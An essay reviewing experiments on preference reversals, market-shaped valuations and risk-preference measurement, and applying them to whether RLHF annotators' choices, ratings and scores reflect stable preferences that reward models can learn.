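*Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) reviews the experiments in which preference reversals faded. Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu ran a money pump on anyone whose choices and prices conflicted. People soon stopped reversing, and they stayed consistent when given new pairs of gambles. Todd Cherry and colleagues found that the effect extended even to hypothetical gambles whose prizes were experiences such as seeing a grizzly bear. People became consistent mainly by lowering their price for the $ bet, the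 one with a small chance of a large prize.

Loomes and colleagues point out that shoppers rarely encounter a money pump unless someone is conning them. The result is also weak evidence that people discovered preferences they already had, because people lose money to a money pump only when they are inconsistent. They could have escaped it by keeping their high price for the $ bet and choosing that bet too. They lowered the price instead, perhaps because they trusted their choices more, or only because a price is easier to change.

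In James Cox and David Grether's repeated auctions, reversals became less lopsided over the experiment and, to a lesser extent, less common. The person who asked the least for a bet sold it at the second-lowest asking price, so the announced price was always near the bottom of what people were asking. If people moved towards that price, their asking prices would fall, probably furthest for the $ bet, whose large prize leaves room for a wide range of prices. Reversals would then fade without anyone learning what they wanted. Cox and Grether's data do show that asking prices followed earlier market prices.

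An experiment with coffee mugs by Jack Knetsch, Fang-Fang Tang and Richard Thaler makes this explanation more credible. Sellers usually ask more for a mug than buyers offer. In repeated auctions among ten people where the second-highest offer or second-lowest asking price set the price, buyers' offers rose and sellers' asking prices fell, as if experience were removing the gap. When the ninth-highest offer or ninth-lowest asking price set it instead, offers fell and asking prices rose, so the same kind of experience widened the gap.

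The economist John List studied sports card traders outside the laboratory. He found that the gap between buying and selling prices was smallest among the most experienced traders. This fits Plott's hypothesis, although people who part with their cards easily may also be more likely to become regular traders. List also found that professional dealers, despite their experience, were prone to a "more is less" effect, in which people value the plainly worse option more highly.

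### One discrepancy fades and another stays

Loomes and colleagues designed their own auctions to distinguish traders correcting their mistakes from traders drifting toward the market price. They set the market price at the median asking price or offer, so that on average it would not pull traders' prices up or down. They gave 175 students a $ bet with a 19% chance of £18 and a P bet with an 81% chance of £4. Groups of five or seven traded each bet for six rounds as sellers and six as buyers, and at the end everyone chose between the two bets.

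| | Round 1 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference between selling and buying prices of the $ bet | £1.65 | £0.20 |
| Chose the P bet but asked more for the $ bet | 49 people | 42 people |
| Chose the $ bet but asked more for the P bet | 10 people | 19 people |
| Chose the P bet but offered more for the $ bet | 39 people | 41 people |
| Chose the $ bet but offered more for the P bet | 10 people | 12 people |

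The difference between selling and buying prices in the market nearly disappeared, but reversals persisted. In both directions combined, 59 people reversed with their first asking prices and 61 with their last. Since everyone made the choice only once, the experiment can't rule out that repeated choosing would have changed the result.

Loomes and colleagues suggest that the auctions corrected people's mistakes about how auctions work. Some people asked high and offered low, as they would when bargaining, and stopped when they lost a trade because of it. But someone who prices the $ bet by starting from £18 and adjusting downwards isn't misunderstanding the auction. She learns from the feedback whether she traded, but not that she has put the two bets in the wrong order.

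Braga, Humphrey and Starmer (2009), in *Market experience eliminates some anomalies--and creates new ones*, found that reversals disappeared after a moderate amount of trading, but that with more trading people began to reverse in the opposite direction. If experience had been uncovering a ranking that choices and prices share, the reversals should have disappeared for good. Braga and colleagues attribute the change to a tendency to lower bids after a bad outcome. A $ bet usually pays nothing, so people who react this way will probably keep lowering their bids for it past the point where their prices agree with their choices.

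Bids showed little sign of following the market price, which counts against the narrow form of the shaping hypothesis but supports a broader version, in which people learn from whatever feedback the setting provides. Participants learned to be consistent from the money pump, to stop bargaining from the median auction, and to avoid losing bets from having made them.

### Similar groups that end in different places

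The most direct test puts similar people in separate markets. In *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, Tufano (2008) randomly assigned 200 students to 32 small markets with a median-price rule and ran each market six times. The students named a price for drinking 60 millilitres of vinegar mixed with Lucozade, a soft drink. They had all tasted it, and anyone who traded drank it on the spot, so they had plenty of opportunity to learn how bad it was.

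In the first round, the market a student was in explained 17% of the variation in prices, close to the roughly 16% that chance alone would produce with so many small groups. By the sixth round it explained 57%, as prices had converged within markets and diverged between them. Students didn't need to know the market price to judge how the vinegar tasted to them. If they had been discovering how much they disliked the drink, prices should have stayed similar across markets, since chance had given each a similar mix of people.

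Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016), in *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?*, found a more mixed result with 204 students. Each owned a lottery with a 95% chance of £1 and a 5% chance of £50, worth £3.45 on average. Before trading, they predicted the price in another group by picking from a list of ranges. One list started at "£20 or more" and went down, while the other started at £1 to £2 and went up. This irrelevant difference affected prices, which averaged £10.19 in the first round after the high list and £6.90 after the low one. After eight rounds, the averages had fallen to £6.33 and £4.38, which were closer together but still significantly different.

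In another part of the experiment, Isoni and colleagues largely removed market discipline. They gave some students a lottery with an 80% chance of £2 and a 20% chance of £9, and put them in a market with owners of better lotteries, where the price was always between £7 and £9. Nearly all of them could sell at a large profit whatever they asked, so asking too much rarely cost them anything. Their average asking price still rose from £4.64 to £5.67 in eight rounds. Among students who traded the same lottery only with each other, it fell from £4.25 to £3.83.

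The students with inflated prices then moved to new groups in which everybody owned the same lottery. Their asking prices dropped as soon as they learned they had new partners, before they saw a new price. Eight rounds later, the market price was £4.42, compared with £3.68 for those who had never seen the high prices.

Neither account explains all of this. If the students had no preference, it is unclear why their prices should fall back before anything in the new market gave them a reason to. If they had an exact one, the old prices should have stopped mattering. Isoni and colleagues suggest that each person has a range of values. Someone might be sure that a lottery is worth between £3 and £5 to her but be unable to narrow it further. If she asks £6 and misses a sale at £5.50, she knows she has made a mistake. If she asks £4.50 and the price is £4, she can't tell whether she has lost anything.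 The market then gives her no reason to change her asking price, so where in the range it stays can depend on chance.

This is also the best reading of the other auctions. Experience can uncover the limits of what a person finds acceptable, and the setting determines where their valuation falls within those limits. This reading fits the evidence from anchoring that people value things within rough ranges, and it implies that Plott and his critics are each partly right.

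### Getting to know the options

Traders in an auction learn about prices, but a person might need experience with the options themselves. In *Constructing Stable Preferences*, Hoeffler and Ariely (1999) argue that people new to a kind of product construct their preferences and later develop stable ones. They played 84 students unpleasant noises that varied in loudness and length. The worse noises mostly earned more points towards the students' pay. Some students began by reading descriptions of the noises and some by listening to them. Others chose between pairs, which were either easy, because the noises differed only in pay, or hard, because each noise was better in some way.

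All the students then made 45 choices among ten new noises and divided 100 points among the ten. Hoeffler and Ariely counted a violation whenever a student had chosen one noise over another but later gave it fewer points. The students who had begun by listening had violations in 35% of their first nine choices and 21% of their last nine. Those who had begun with hard choices showed no significant trend, which Hoeffler and Ariely take to mean that their preferences had already settled. The evidence for this is weak, because the four groups didn't differ significantly in their total number of violations. There is clearer evidence that students who had practised on easy pairs were more confident in their later choices than those who had practised on hard ones, but no sign that they were more consistent.

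In another of their studies, 39 students chose from 12 sets of three microwave ovens and then rated all the ovens. In the first six sets, 60% of their choices were ovens they later rated below another in the same set, and this fell to 49% in the last six. Random choice would give about 67%, so their preferences were hardly settled even at the end.

Students could become more consistent in this way whether they were discovering their preferences or creating them. They gave their ratings last, so even if a student had made up a rule during the experiment, her later choices would match her ratings better than her earlier choices did. To tell the difference, Hoeffler and Ariely would have had to start students off with different habits and see whether they ended up with the same ranking.

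*Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2005) varied whether people first considered paying for an experience or being paid for it. Ariely read a minute of Walt Whitman's poetry to 81 students and announced a 15-minute reading. Students whose social security number ended in an odd digit said whether they would attend if he paid them that many dollars, and those with an even digit said whether they would pay that much to attend. Both questions were on the same sheet, so everyone could see that chance had decided which one they answered. When the students were then asked whether they would attend for free, 49% of those who had considered paying said yes, compared with 9% of those who had considered being paid.

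For roughly two students in five, the opening question seems to have determined whether hearing the poetry was a benefit or a chore, even after they had heard some of it. This is a larger change than in the experiments with prices, where people agreed that the noise was bad. But the average student in both groups wanted to be paid to attend, $1.13 in one and $4.46 in the other, so the question didn't turn a chore into a benefit for the group as a whole. The students had also heard only a minute of poetry, and someone who had been to several readings might know very well whether she enjoyed them.

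Ariely co-wrote both of these papers, and given the doubts about some of his other work, the auctions run by other researchers are safer evidence. In those auctions, as in the Tom Sawyer experiment, trying something wasn't enough to settle how much people valued it. Tufano's students tasted the vinegar before they named a price, and some drank it repeatedly, but their prices still followed those of the other people in the room.

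### Raising the stakes

In many experiments with gambles, a reversal costs almost nothing. The two bets that Loomes and colleagues used differ in average value by only 18 pence, so a student had little reason to think hard about which she preferred. Werner Pommerehne, Friedrich Schneider and Peter Zweifel therefore raised the payoffs and made one bet in a pair worth more on average than the other. Slovic reports that they still found a substantial share of reversals. So did Marc Knez and Vernon Smith, who let people trade the bets, and Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and John O'Brien, who ran money pumps on inconsistent people.

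These results and the casino reversals make it unlikely that people reverse their preferences from lack of effort. But they don't show that people have no underlying preference. People who try harder to judge the lines in an optical illusion usually still get them wrong, although the lines have definite lengths. Similarly, a bias in pricing could distort an existing preference however large the reward. Gambles for chips and small sums also don't show how people would choose a house or an operation, which they might discuss with others for weeks.

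Rewards also have different effects in different tasks. If a question has a right answer, paying people for it gives them a reason to look for it. In a well-designed auction, the reward only gives people a reason not to misreport their valuations. It doesn't help someone decide whether the $ bet is worth £3 or £4 to her. Higher stakes therefore ought to help most with errors of fact and calculation, and least with trade-offs.

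### Annotators who don't live with the answers

An annotator typically judges text she has never seen before, written in reply to somebody else's question, and then moves on to the next pair. If she picks a polished answer that gives the wrong dose of a medicine, nothing happens to her, though a user who relied on it might discover the error. By Plott's standard, her answers come from the beginning of the process no matter how many pairs she has judged, because nothing has exposed her mistakes.

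If an annotator would change her verdict on learning of a factual error, a developer can reasonably treat that verdict as a mistake, and a reward model that reproduces it has missed what she wanted. Developers could reduce such mistakes by having annotators use the answers for a task, such as fixing a program or passing a test, before judging them.

It does less to settle the choice between A and B if she already knows both are accurate. Using B would show her how long it takes to read and whether she enjoys it, but not necessarily how many seconds of reading the polish is worth. People in the auctions faced the same kind of trade-off, and experience only narrowed the range.

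Feedback from other annotators could distort ratings. Suppose a developer randomly divides annotators into two teams and, after each round, tells them their team's median rating for answers like B. By chance, the median is 5 in one team and 6 in the other. Each annotator then moves her rating halfway towards her team's median. An annotator in the first team who began at 7 goes to 6, 5.5 and then 5.25, while one in the second who began at 4 goes to 5, 5.5 and then 5.75. After three rounds, the annotator who initially liked B much more rates it lower than the other does. The developer would see agreement rising within each team, as it did in Tufano's markets, and might conclude that the annotators were learning what they preferred.

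If Hoeffler and Ariely are right, an annotator who practices on easy pairs, such as A and gibberish, will become confident without becoming more consistent about A and B. Her confidence would then be a poor reason for the developer to give her verdicts extra weight.

Practice is unlikely to make C, the gibberish, attractive, because it lies far outside the range that anyone would accept. The ranking of A and B is more like a price within that range. If annotators who started with opposite habits came to agree about A and B after using many such answers, without seeing each other's verdicts, that would be good evidence of a preference that their first verdicts had failed to express. A reward model trained on those first verdicts could then have missed it. If the annotators never came to agree, the model's ranking would depend on which annotators the developer hired and what habits they started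 with.

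## Whether agreement between methods shows that a preference exists

Agreement between annotators who started with different habits would be evidence of a preference, and agreement between one annotator's answers in several formats might be too. Suppose she picks A in a comparison, rates it higher and would pay more for it. If each format distorts answers in its own way, it would be a coincidence if all the distortions favoured A. A better explanation is that all three answers reflect the same thing, most obviously a preference for A.

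### How much three matching answers are worth

Suppose that a stable preference for A makes each format favour A with probability 0.8, and that someone with no preference favours A half the time. If the formats go wrong independently, three verdicts for A are about four times as likely with the preference as without it:

0.8³ / 0.5³ = 0.512 / 0.125 ≈ 4.1

Someone who started with even odds should now be about 80% confident that the annotator prefers A.

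If the formats share one bias, so that the second and third always repeat the first, the three verdicts provide only as much evidence as one. The ratio is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, which raises a 50% probability to about 62%. Adding more formats with the same bias would not raise it further.

A single conflicting result also leaves almost no evidence either way. If the formats are independent and two favour A while the third favours B, the ratio is (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2)/0.125, or about 1.02.

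The 80% figure assumes that the annotator either prefers A or has no preference. If she might instead prefer B, three verdicts for A are less conclusive. Someone who starts with a 50% chance that she has no preference, 25% that she prefers A and 25% that she prefers B should end up about 66% confident that she prefers A.

### Testing whether methods share a bias

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) set out a way to check whether methods agree because they measure the same trait. They define reliability as agreement between very similar methods and validity as agreement between very different ones. To test validity, researchers measure at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and compare all the correlations.

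One example comes from a 1934 study of schoolchildren. Classmates judged each child's courtesy and honesty, and a word-association test was supposed to measure the same traits.

| | Courtesy, judged by classmates | Honesty, judged by classmates |
|---|---|---|
| Courtesy, judged by classmates | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Honesty, judged by classmates | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Courtesy, word test | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Honesty, word test | 0.06 | 0.12 |

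The 0.82 and 0.80 are reliabilities. The two measures of honesty correlate at 0.12, while the classmates' judgements of honesty and courtesy correlate at 0.74. The classmates hardly distinguished the two traits, perhaps because of a halo effect, in which a general impression of someone influences judgements of their specific traits. The word test was also unreliable, which limits how strongly it could correlate with any other measure.

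Campbell and Fiske require two measures of the same trait to correlate clearly above zero. The two measures should also correlate more strongly than measures of different traits do, whether or not those share a method. The pattern of correlations between traits should also be the same whichever method researchers use. The measures of honesty fail the second requirement, because the classmates' judgements of honesty correlate slightly better with the word test for courtesy than with the word test for honesty.

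A developer could run the same test on annotators by using both ratings and choices to measure how much each annotator prefers short answers to long ones, and formal answers to casual ones. Annotators who tend to use the ends of a rating scale will seem to have strong preferences about both length and formality. Their length and formality ratings would then agree with each other better than either agrees with their choices.

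Correlations compare people with one another, though, and a reward model has to rank answers. Suppose three annotators favour A over B by 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 when they choose, and each moves 0.9 towards B when she rates. Their ratings then favour B by 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The two formats correlate perfectly because every annotator shifts by the same amount, yet all three have reversed their preference. Formats can also agree completely without a correlation showing it. If everyone rejects gibberish equally strongly in both formats, there are no differences between people for a correlation to measure.

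### Willingness to take risks

Risk preference, meaning how willing someone is to take risks, is a useful test case because researchers have measured it in many different ways. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of it in a daylong session. Some questionnaires covered hypothetical choices, such as how likely participants would be to go white-water rafting at high water. Others covered actual behaviour, such as how many cigarettes they smoked a day. In laboratory tasks, mostly for real money, participants chose between lotteries or inflated a simulated balloon. Six months later, 109 of them repeated all the measures.

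| Average correlation | Questionnaires | Reported behaviour | Laboratory tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| With questionnaires | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| With reported behaviour | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| With laboratory tasks | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| With the same measure six months later | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Knowing that someone takes a lot of risks in one laboratory task therefore barely helps to predict what they will do in another. Frey and colleagues did find a general factor, a single score for each person that helps to predict many of the measures. It was stable, with a correlation of 0.85 over six months, but it accounted for only about 19% of the variation across the 39 measures and for little or none of the variation in the laboratory tasks.

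According to Holzmeister and Stefan (2020), in *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited*, Andreas Pedroni and colleagues (2017) compared six laboratory methods of eliciting risk preference and found that people's choices varied substantially between them, even after allowing for measurement error and skill with numbers. Individuals also didn't consistently follow either expected utility theory or prospect theory from one task to the next. The two 2017 papers use the same dataset, as the University of Basel notes, so they aren't independent evidence.

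*A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result in data from 579,114 people and 358 measures. Questionnaires correlated with each other at 0.41 on average, laboratory tasks at 0.20, and measures of different kinds at about 0.1 or less.

Measurement noise explains some of the low agreement. The correlation between two noisy measures of the same thing can be no higher than the square root of the product of their reliabilities. Bagaïni and colleagues put the average reliability of questionnaires at 0.61 and of laboratory tasks at 0.25, so a questionnaire and a task can correlate at about 0.39 at most. An observed correlation of 0.1 would be about 0.26 without the noise, which is still low. Bagaïni and colleagues also found that reliability explained less than 1% of the differences in how well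 pairs of measures agreed.

The laboratory tasks are harder to interpret. With a reliability of 0.25, two tasks could correlate at most at 0.25. The average correlation was 0.20, so the tasks' poor agreement in these data could be mostly noise. But the tasks that Frey and colleagues used were more reliable and agreed even less. Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, suggest that measurement error may also explain why risk aversion has only mixed links with behavior outside the laboratory.

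If people's choices differed between tasks only because of noise, they shouldn't know that they are taking more risk in one task than in another. Holzmeister and Stefan tested this with 198 students and four tasks. In one, the students collected up to 100 boxes worth 50 cents each, knowing that a bomb in one of the boxes would destroy all their earnings. In another, they picked one of six lotteries. Fewer than half of the comparisons between two tasks showed the same risk preference, roughly the share that Holzmeister and Stefan got by drawing at random from the students' choices. But the students tended to rate their choices as riskier in the tasks where they had taken more risk. This makes confusion a less likely explanation. It doesn't show that the students wanted to take different risks in each task, since someone can know that she took a big risk without having any reason for it.

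The evidence supports lasting differences between people in how they describe their attitude to risk and, to some extent, in what they report doing. It gives little support to the idea that each person trades risk against money at the same rate from one task to the next. This matters for A and B because choosing between them also depends on the rate at which a person trades correctness against polish.

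### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media companies mostly learn what users want from engagement, such as liking a post, replying to it or lingering over it. Asking users what they want to see gives different answers. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then said whether they wanted more tweets like each one.

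Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated the political tweets it selected 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform when the algorithm chose their tweets. If time spent and stated wishes measured the same preference, the algorithm's political tweets should have been rated higher.

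Engagement also covers several kinds of behaviour. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compared the values that 715 American users said they held with the values in posts on X. Users' stated values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the values in posts from accounts they followed, but the correlation was -0.15 for posts the algorithm promoted. For likes and reposts, the correlations with stated values were between 0.22 and 0.41, but for replies they were about -0.07 among Democrats and 0.06 among Republicans. Only about 65 of the 961 recorded engagements (6.8%) were replies, so those last two figures are very uncertain.

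Replies probably stand apart because people often reply to a post to object to it, so a reply doesn't show that someone wanted to see the post. X's published code has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like, so the algorithm could easily promote posts that annoy people. The difference between replies and the other measures doesn't show that these users lack preferences about what they read. Likes, reposts, follows and stated values all roughly agree, although a wish to look good could influence all four.

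### Other reasons for agreement and disagreement

Different formats can agree because people rely on the same cue in all of them. For chatbot answers, that cue might be fluency, or how smoothly the text reads. Suppose fluency leads people with no stable preference to favour B, the polished answer, 80% of the time in every format. Three verdicts for B are then just as likely without a preference as with one, so their agreement is not evidence that a preference exists.

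Fluency is a distortion if the annotator takes smooth prose as a sign of accuracy, but not if they simply enjoy it. Campbell and Fiske similarly point out that one researcher may want to remove a habit of answering tests that another wants to measure. A developer could find out which is true of annotators by writing a smooth and a clumsy version of both A and B, and telling them which facts are correct. If they still favour the smooth version whatever it contains, they probably like smoothness for its own sake.

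Agreement can also come from memory. An annotator who remembers choosing A may rate it higher to be consistent, much as people seem to treat the first price they give as a precedent. Frey and colleagues gave participants the questionnaires together and in a fixed order, which could have inflated the correlations. They reply that the laboratory tasks were also given together and barely correlated. This reply is not very convincing, because it is easier to remember calling yourself a risk-taker than to match a choice of lottery to the number of times you pumped a balloon.

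They also point out that question order can't explain why answers stayed stable for six months. This is a better reply, though a mistaken self-image could last that long too. Reports from other people are more helpful, since those people can't be remembering the person's questionnaire answers. Frey and colleagues cite a meta-analysis on impulsivity, a related trait, in which other people's reports correlated at about 0.5 with self-reports but only about 0.1 with laboratory tasks.

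Disagreement is just as hard to interpret, because the methods may be measuring different things. *The link between cognitive abilities and risk preference depends on measurement* (Olschewski, Rieskamp and Hertwig, 2023) found that people with better working memory and number skills described themselves as slightly more tolerant of risk. Laboratory tasks showed no such link on average, and the results differed widely between tasks. Similarly, an annotator's comparisons might mostly show which answer she thinks is correct, while her ratings show how much she enjoyed reading each one. She could then have stable preferences about both correctness and enjoyment even though the two formats conflict.

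Holzmeister and Stefan argue that nobody can test whether preferences are stable without assuming that the methods are equivalent, and vice versa. Repeating a single format, as Frey and colleagues did, avoids part of this problem, but a stable bias in that format would also make the repeated results agree.

### What agreement is worth on each view

Anyone who believes a stable preference underlies the answers should regard agreement between independent formats as some of the best evidence available, but it can't rule out a bias the formats share. If choices, ratings and prices all put A ahead by 0.4, the annotator might prefer A by 0.4, or she might prefer B by 0.5 while every format shifts her answers towards A by 0.9. The second explanation is less plausible the more the formats differ.

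Psychologists who think that people construct preferences can accept that the methods agree but deny that the preference existed beforehand, since someone who works out her answer in the same way each time will also be consistent. The calculation with three formats leaves out this possibility, because it assumes that a person without a prior preference answers at random. Both theories predict that annotators choosing between A and gibberish will reject the gibberish in every format, so that result does not favor either theory.

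If preferences are dispositions, an annotator who tends to favour A in all three formats has a broad preference for A, even if a single cue such as fluency explains it. Whether the methods are independent matters only for predicting her choices in a fourth format, because three similar formats are a poor guide to a very different one.

An interpretationist would treat the three answers as part of a larger body of evidence. An interpreter who maintains that the annotator really prefers B would have to explain all three answers as mistakes. That explanation could be reasonable if the same cue influenced all three answers, particularly if she says elsewhere that she was judging accuracy and had misread A.

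Bernheim and Rangel's standard doesn't require an explanation of why the methods agree. But three formats are only a sample of the conditions that count under it, and a fourth format could still leave A and B unranked.

A reward model that ranks gibberish above A contradicts the agreed answer on every one of these views. For A and B, one comparison favours A but one pair of ratings favours B. If the annotator has a stable preference either way, one format was right and the other wrong, which has a probability of 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. If she has no preference, the same two answers have a probability of 0.25. A 50% starting probability that she has a stable preference therefore falls to about 39%, so a single conflict between formats is only weak evidence that there was no preference for the reward model to miss.

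## What annotators' answers contain

Sometimes an annotator judges the same answer twice. If her two judgements are far apart, she may have had no preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues, who doubt that annotators always have the preferences RLHF assumes, looked for such cases in two datasets.

The idea of a non-attitude, an answer from someone who holds no view, comes from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that on several issues many people gave almost random answers when interviewers repeated a question months later. People may give such an answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and annotators also get paid for answering.

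### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into four categories and match them with tests.

| Kind of answer | What lies behind it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, only a wish to complete the task | Repeat the question later |
| Constructed preference | A judgement made on the spot from whatever stands out | Reword the question without changing its meaning |
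| Measurement artefact | Inattention or confusion about the task | Present the options in a different order |
| Genuine preference | A real view, perhaps not yet settled | Should pass all the tests |

A fourth test checks whether someone's positions on related questions are consistent with each other. None of the tests can detect when annotators understand the question differently. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both may answer consistently and have genuine preferences, but about different things.

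The tests don't reliably separate the categories either. Someone who constructs the same preference every time will pass them all, and someone whose real preference is easily distorted by wording will fail the second test.

### One greeting, three scores

In PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot answers out of 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where a person's scores for the same answer from the same model differed by at least 15 points. One annotator typed "Hello" and scored the same reply, a friendly offer of help, 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

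They classified 25 of the 44 cases, including this one, as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. In one of those 14, somebody gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could seem either balanced or evasive. Four cases were artefacts, such as a score of 91 for a chatbot that had only repeated the user's words. Only one was a genuine but unsettled preference.

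These proportions can't show how common non-attitudes are, because the researchers selected the cases for being inconsistent. The larger pool had 683 pairs of similar items, with both items in a pair scored by the same person. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 pairs (20%), and the chatbot had given the same answer both times in only 65 of those.

The researchers also sorted the cases themselves, partly by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about such content. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and the like as non-attitudes. They treat this pattern as support for their categories, but their sorting method nearly guarantees it.

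The annotator who scored the greeting may have thought it was fine every time but not known what score a fine greeting deserves. If so, she had no fixed score for it but may still have been able to rank it against other replies, like the students who priced keyboards. A better test would put the greeting beside a reply that insults her. If she picked the greeting every time, she would have a preference that her scores did not show. A reward model could learn that preference from her comparisons, but probably not from her scores.

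### The same request in different words

The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 annotators' scores for how harmful various prompts are. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. There were 281 cases in which an annotator scored both prompts in a pair. The two scores were within 15 points of each other in 71% of these cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%.

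| Subject of the two prompts | Average harm scores | Within 15 points | More than 30 apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where Goldman Sachs executives studied | 6.2 and 6.2 | 89% | 5% |
| Reverse-engineering an app to find its weaknesses | 48.2 and 49.3 | 63% | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 58% | 24% |

More than a fifth of annotators changed their score for the app by over 30 points, but the average moved by only one point because the changes cancelled out. The changes didn't cancel out for the reactor, where one annotator gave 100 to one version and 0 to the other.

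A single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and the reactor pair is debatable. One prompt asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms. The other asks for a plan to maximise power output, which an annotator might mistake for an engineering question, so scoring the two differently is not clearly inconsistent. In four other pairs, the researcher judged one prompt to be worse, and annotators scored the milder prompt more than 15 points above the worse one in only 8% of responses. Here too, the order in which annotators rank prompts seems more stable than the scores they give.

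Their most alarming result is that removing the more inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of annotators also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. But the measure behind both figures doesn't use repeated questions. The researchers grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each annotator

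inconsistency = variance of her scores within a theme / variance expected if she had scored random prompts

Suppose an annotator gives 20 to a question about how to avoid self-injury and 90 to a request for instructions. This raises her ratio, even though the distinction is sensible. Someone who gives 95 to everything about self-harm gets a low ratio. This may partly explain why the "consistent" annotators are also the stricter ones.

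In simulated panels of five annotators, reported in an appendix, the verdict flipped for 17 prompts when the panels came only from the more consistent half of the annotators, and for 11 when they came only from the less consistent half. The choice of annotators affects the verdicts, but this doesn't show that the annotators the filter removes had no preferences.

### Swapping the answer someone chose

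People often fail to notice when something they chose is secretly swapped for something they rejected, which psychologists call choice blindness. In the original experiment, which used photographs of faces, people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) repeated the experiment with chatbot answers.

Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of answers from a public RLHF dataset. After half of their choices, they saw an answer on a new page, presented as the one they had selected, and were asked to explain why. Four times per person, it was the answer they had rejected. People objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four. One participant chose an explanation of why people call Lucifer the morning star, then praised the swapped answer, which described Lucifer as a planet, as specific and accurate.

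These people may have had no preference, but they may also have forgotten which answer they chose. They had just read two unfamiliar texts and could see only one of them. A person who can't remember which of two wines she liked better may still pick the same one when she tastes both again. Others may have noticed the swap and not bothered to mention it.

Participants' explanations suggest that many remembered something about their original choice. In 69 of the 200 swaps, their reasons fitted the answer they had chosen rather than the substitute they were shown. In 42, the reasons fitted the substitute, and in 71 they were too vague to match to either. Someone who gives reasons for an answer she can no longer see presumably had those reasons when she chose it. The 42 explanations that fitted the substitute are better evidence that people make up reasons afterwards, though a person can praise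 an answer she would still rank second. Nine participants never objected to a swap but described the trick in a questionnaire at the end, and 40% showed some awareness of it.

The responses in each pair also seem to have been close in quality. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. People would probably notice a swap more often if one response were much better than the other.

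Showing people both answers again and asking them to choose would be a better test of whether a preference survives. Wu cites an experiment with faces in which swaps carried over into people's later choices. Accepting a swap can therefore change a preference or create one, much as a first price sets a precedent for later ones. It remains unclear whether people had a preference before the swap.

### Reward models trained on reversed labels

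An undetected swap doesn't corrupt the training data by itself, because the annotator has already recorded her choice. To test how unreliable choices would affect reward models, Wu trained models on the same dataset after randomly reversing 10% to 50% of the labels.

The example of A and B shows what to expect. If 60% of people choose A and a developer reverses 30% of the labels, A still wins in

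0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54

of the comparisons. The order survives, but the gap between the scores shrinks from 0.405 to 0.16. Something similar happened in the experiment. In the smaller of two models, the average gap had halved once about 16% of the labels were wrong. Yet with 30% wrong, its accuracy on intact labels was only 4.5 percentage points lower than that of a model trained on clean data. A developer who looked only at accuracy might not notice much of a problem.

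At 50%, the labels are pure noise. Wu used this model to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. The more answers it could choose from, the higher it scored its pick, but a reward model trained on the original labels rated its picks no better than random ones. Any scoring system would produce this rise. If every answer gets a random number between 0 and 1, a single answer scores 0.5 on average, while the highest of 64 scores 64/65, or about 0.98. A rising score is therefore no evidence that an AI system is getting closer to what anybody wants. Because Wu judged the picks with another reward model, the experiment also doesn't show whether the original labels recorded preferences.

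Label errors do more damage on close pairs than on clear-cut ones. Reversing the labels on the closest 30% of pairs changed about 40% of the smaller model's verdicts, while reversing them on the most clear-cut 30% changed 23%. Annotators who waver over close pairs would push those labels towards an even split rather than reverse them all, so their wavering should do less harm than the full reversal did.

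### Ratings that contradict comparisons

In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) checked whether ratings and side-by-side comparisons favour the same answers. Annotators either rated each answer alone from 1 to 7 or compared two answers, with ties allowed. The two formats gave different results for about 60% of 500 pairs. Most of these mismatches involved a tie in one format rather than a reversed preference.

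| Result | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner in both formats | 27.3% |
| Tie in both | 13.3% |
| Tie in one, winner in the other | 45.0% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

Ties are common on a seven-point scale because two answers may both deserve a 6 even if one is slightly better. When both formats produced a winner, it was the same answer 66% of the time.

Thirteen people did the ratings and another thirteen did the comparisons, so the study can't show that any individual gave conflicting answers. Some of the conflict must come from disagreement between people. Even within the comparisons, one annotator agreed with the combined verdict of three others only 63% of the time, counting half an agreement when only one side called a tie.

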